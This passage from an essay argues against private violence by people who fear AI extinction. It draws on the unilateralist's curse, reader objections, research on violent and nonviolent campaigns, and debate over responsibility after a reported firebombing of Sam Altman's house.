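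The number of people involved strengthens this argument. Suppose a million people are seriously afraid of AI, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly concluding that an attack would help. About ten of them will reach that conclusion. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with a million people instead of five governments. A rule that permits violence whenever someone is sure it will work would permit all ten attacks, whereas a rule against all private violence would at least restrain those who care about following rules.

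The case of McMahan's patient, who may kill the enemy planning to murder him in a week, doesn't extend to someone who expects an AI company to kill everyone. An AI executive isn't planning a murder, and killing him wouldn't remove the danger, because his company would replace him. The patient has also gone to the police and has nowhere to hide, whereas people who fear AI can still vote, campaign and lobby.

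A philosopher could invent a case in which all these differences disappear and one killing would certainly save the world. Such a case would reopen the earlier dispute about whether moral limits still apply when everyone might die. But nobody deciding what to do about an AI company is in that position, and anyone who thinks they are is probably mistaken.

### Lawless states and successful rebels

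Some commenters objected that states are often unpredictable and that private force is sometimes predictable. One cited the English Civil War. He thought Parliament's force was legitimate, whether or not Parliament counted as part of the state, because it upheld rules that Charles I was breaking. He also thought that a state that suppresses every other basis for trust will use violence capriciously.

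A reader from Russia found Yudkowsky's distinction oddly unintuitive, and realised a day later that this was because of where he lived. Russian laws on fraud and extremism are so broad, he wrote, that everyone has broken one, and officials can punish anyone they choose. Obeying the law therefore doesn't keep a citizen safe, though he can lower his risk by not attracting attention.

These objections show that force isn't lawful in Yudkowsky's sense just because agents of the state use it. He partly anticipated this by limiting his claim to well-functioning states. But a worldwide ban would also have to operate in Russia, where officials could use it against people they already disliked. The Russian reader thought the government there might still enforce the ban effectively, since it had recently ordered technology companies to block customers who use software that hides their location.

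But the objections do little to support private attacks. The same reader said that Russian dissidents had long rejected violence because the regime was better at it and ordinary people would never support them. Another commenter asked what people should do if technology companies used their wealth to keep legislators from acting. Someone replied that violence would then mean fighting the armed forces of the United States, China and any other country that protected its AI industry, which would be far harder than winning a vote.

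Another commenter noted that some violent movements have succeeded, such as the American revolutionaries and the founders of the Soviet Union. He suspected that there were more than the record suggests, because victorious rebels write the history and excuse or erase their violence. He also mentioned the Weathermen, an American group that bombed buildings in the 1970s, because some of its members later got desirable university jobs. Others replied that the violence hadn't ruined these members' careers, but that this didn't show it had advanced the group's aims.

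The revolutions are better examples, but they don't help someone who wants to stop AI. Revolutionaries need to defeat only one government, and can then use its powers themselves. Defeating one government would not stop AI research anywhere else. The commenter who raised the examples also gave a reason to avoid violence even when it can win. It gives power to those who are best at fighting, and they may want something quite different from the movement's original goals.

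### Do nonviolent movements do better?

Yudkowsky wrote that, statistically, nonviolent movements are more likely to reach their goals, especially in countries with working police. Two readers asked to see the numbers. The best known are in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by the political scientists Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth. They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth think nonviolent campaigns succeed more often because more people are able and willing to join them, and because soldiers and officials are more likely to change sides when protesters are peaceful.

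In a 2020 article, Chenoweth reported that nonviolent and violent campaigns had both become less successful since 2010. Fewer than 34 percent of the nonviolent campaigns and only 8 percent of the violent ones had succeeded.

Comparisons of violent and nonviolent campaigns are hard to interpret because movements don't choose their methods at random. If people tend to take up arms against the most brutal governments, violent campaigns will fail more often even if violence doesn't cause the failures. The campaigns also aimed to change who governed a single country, whereas an AI ban needs the cooperation of rival great powers.

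Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006) is more relevant to private attacks. He studied 28 groups that the US State Department listed as foreign terrorist organisations and found that they achieved 7 percent of their 42 policy goals. Groups that mainly attacked civilians did worse than those that mainly attacked soldiers. The list may leave out groups that won and then gave up violence, so the true success rate could be somewhat higher.

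Studies of protest are more mixed. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) found that between 1960 and 1972, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in counties near nonviolent protests led by Black Americans. Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, because rain keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics. He concluded that the violence had probably shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent, enough to decide that year's presidential election. But Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) found that local voters became more supportive of liberal policies after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, probably because it mobilised both Black and white voters.

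A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* had reviewed research on violent and peaceful protest a few months earlier. He was 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work and 90 percent confident that peaceful ones do, but he gave only a 40 percent chance that violence backfires. He relied partly on a 2021 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, and he wasn't sure how well their results apply outside the laboratory. He also found no good evidence about mostly peaceful movements with a few violent supporters, which would be the most relevant comparison for the campaign against superintelligence. Another commenter suspected that few researchers would want to publish a paper showing that violence works.

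People who oppose violence also cannot count on public disgust. One commenter pointed to the 2024 killing of Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, which won the killer a lot of sympathy and started a wide discussion of health insurance. After the attack on Altman, Mowshowitz saw people on Instagram cheering for reasons unrelated to extinction. But a worldwide ban needs the consent of officials and probably the cooperation of AI companies, and sympathy from strangers online would not make up for many of these people being afraid of becoming targets.

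### Who is responsible for a frightened reader?

Critics have also accused people who warn about AI of "stochastic terrorism," meaning speech that makes violence likely even though nobody can predict who will commit it. A forum member predicted in 2023 that messages like Yudkowsky's would lead to attacks, and Alioto said after the firebombing that the TIME essay had helped create the situation.

According to Mowshowitz, the suspect had no formal role in PauseAI but had posted 34 messages on its public chat server, none of which explicitly called for violence. Mowshowitz says nobody knows how much the talk there influenced the suspect and how much his existing beliefs drew him there. If he was psychotic, as his lawyer says, it is even harder to know what effect any particular message had.

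Yudkowsky accepts that a movement's leaders should ask their followers to be peaceful, and says they do. He doesn't think anyone can expect them to succeed every time, because some people in any large population are mentally ill. He argues that society couldn't discuss any serious danger if people had to withhold warnings because one madman might react violently.

Mowshowitz also asks his own side to stop calling AI developers evil or "mass murderers," and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, even if they think this is true. This seems right, because such language makes a particular person look like a legitimate target and adds little to the warning about AI. He notes that leading politicians in both American parties often talk about their opponents this way.

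But no wording can make the warning harmless, because even a calm statement that AI will probably kill everyone's children is terrifying. Altman signed a 2023 public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so he can hardly object to others raising the subject. After the attack, he published a photograph of his husband and young son, hoping to evoke empathy at a time when others might be encouraging violence against him. He also suggested that a critical profile in The New Yorker might have contributed to the attack. Even so, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified," as SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) reported.

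If writers are responsible for what an unstable reader might do, so are those who say that a sincere believer in AI extinction would be violent. Yudkowsky complained that some supporters of faster AI development had taunted worried people for not attacking anyone, although a commenter pointed out that one of the posts he reproduced was a joke making the same point he was. Yudkowsky defended his opponents' right to argue that a belief in extinction implies violence, even though a disturbed person might believe them. Their argument could be more dangerous than a warning about AI, because it implies that frightened people who stay peaceful are hypocrites.
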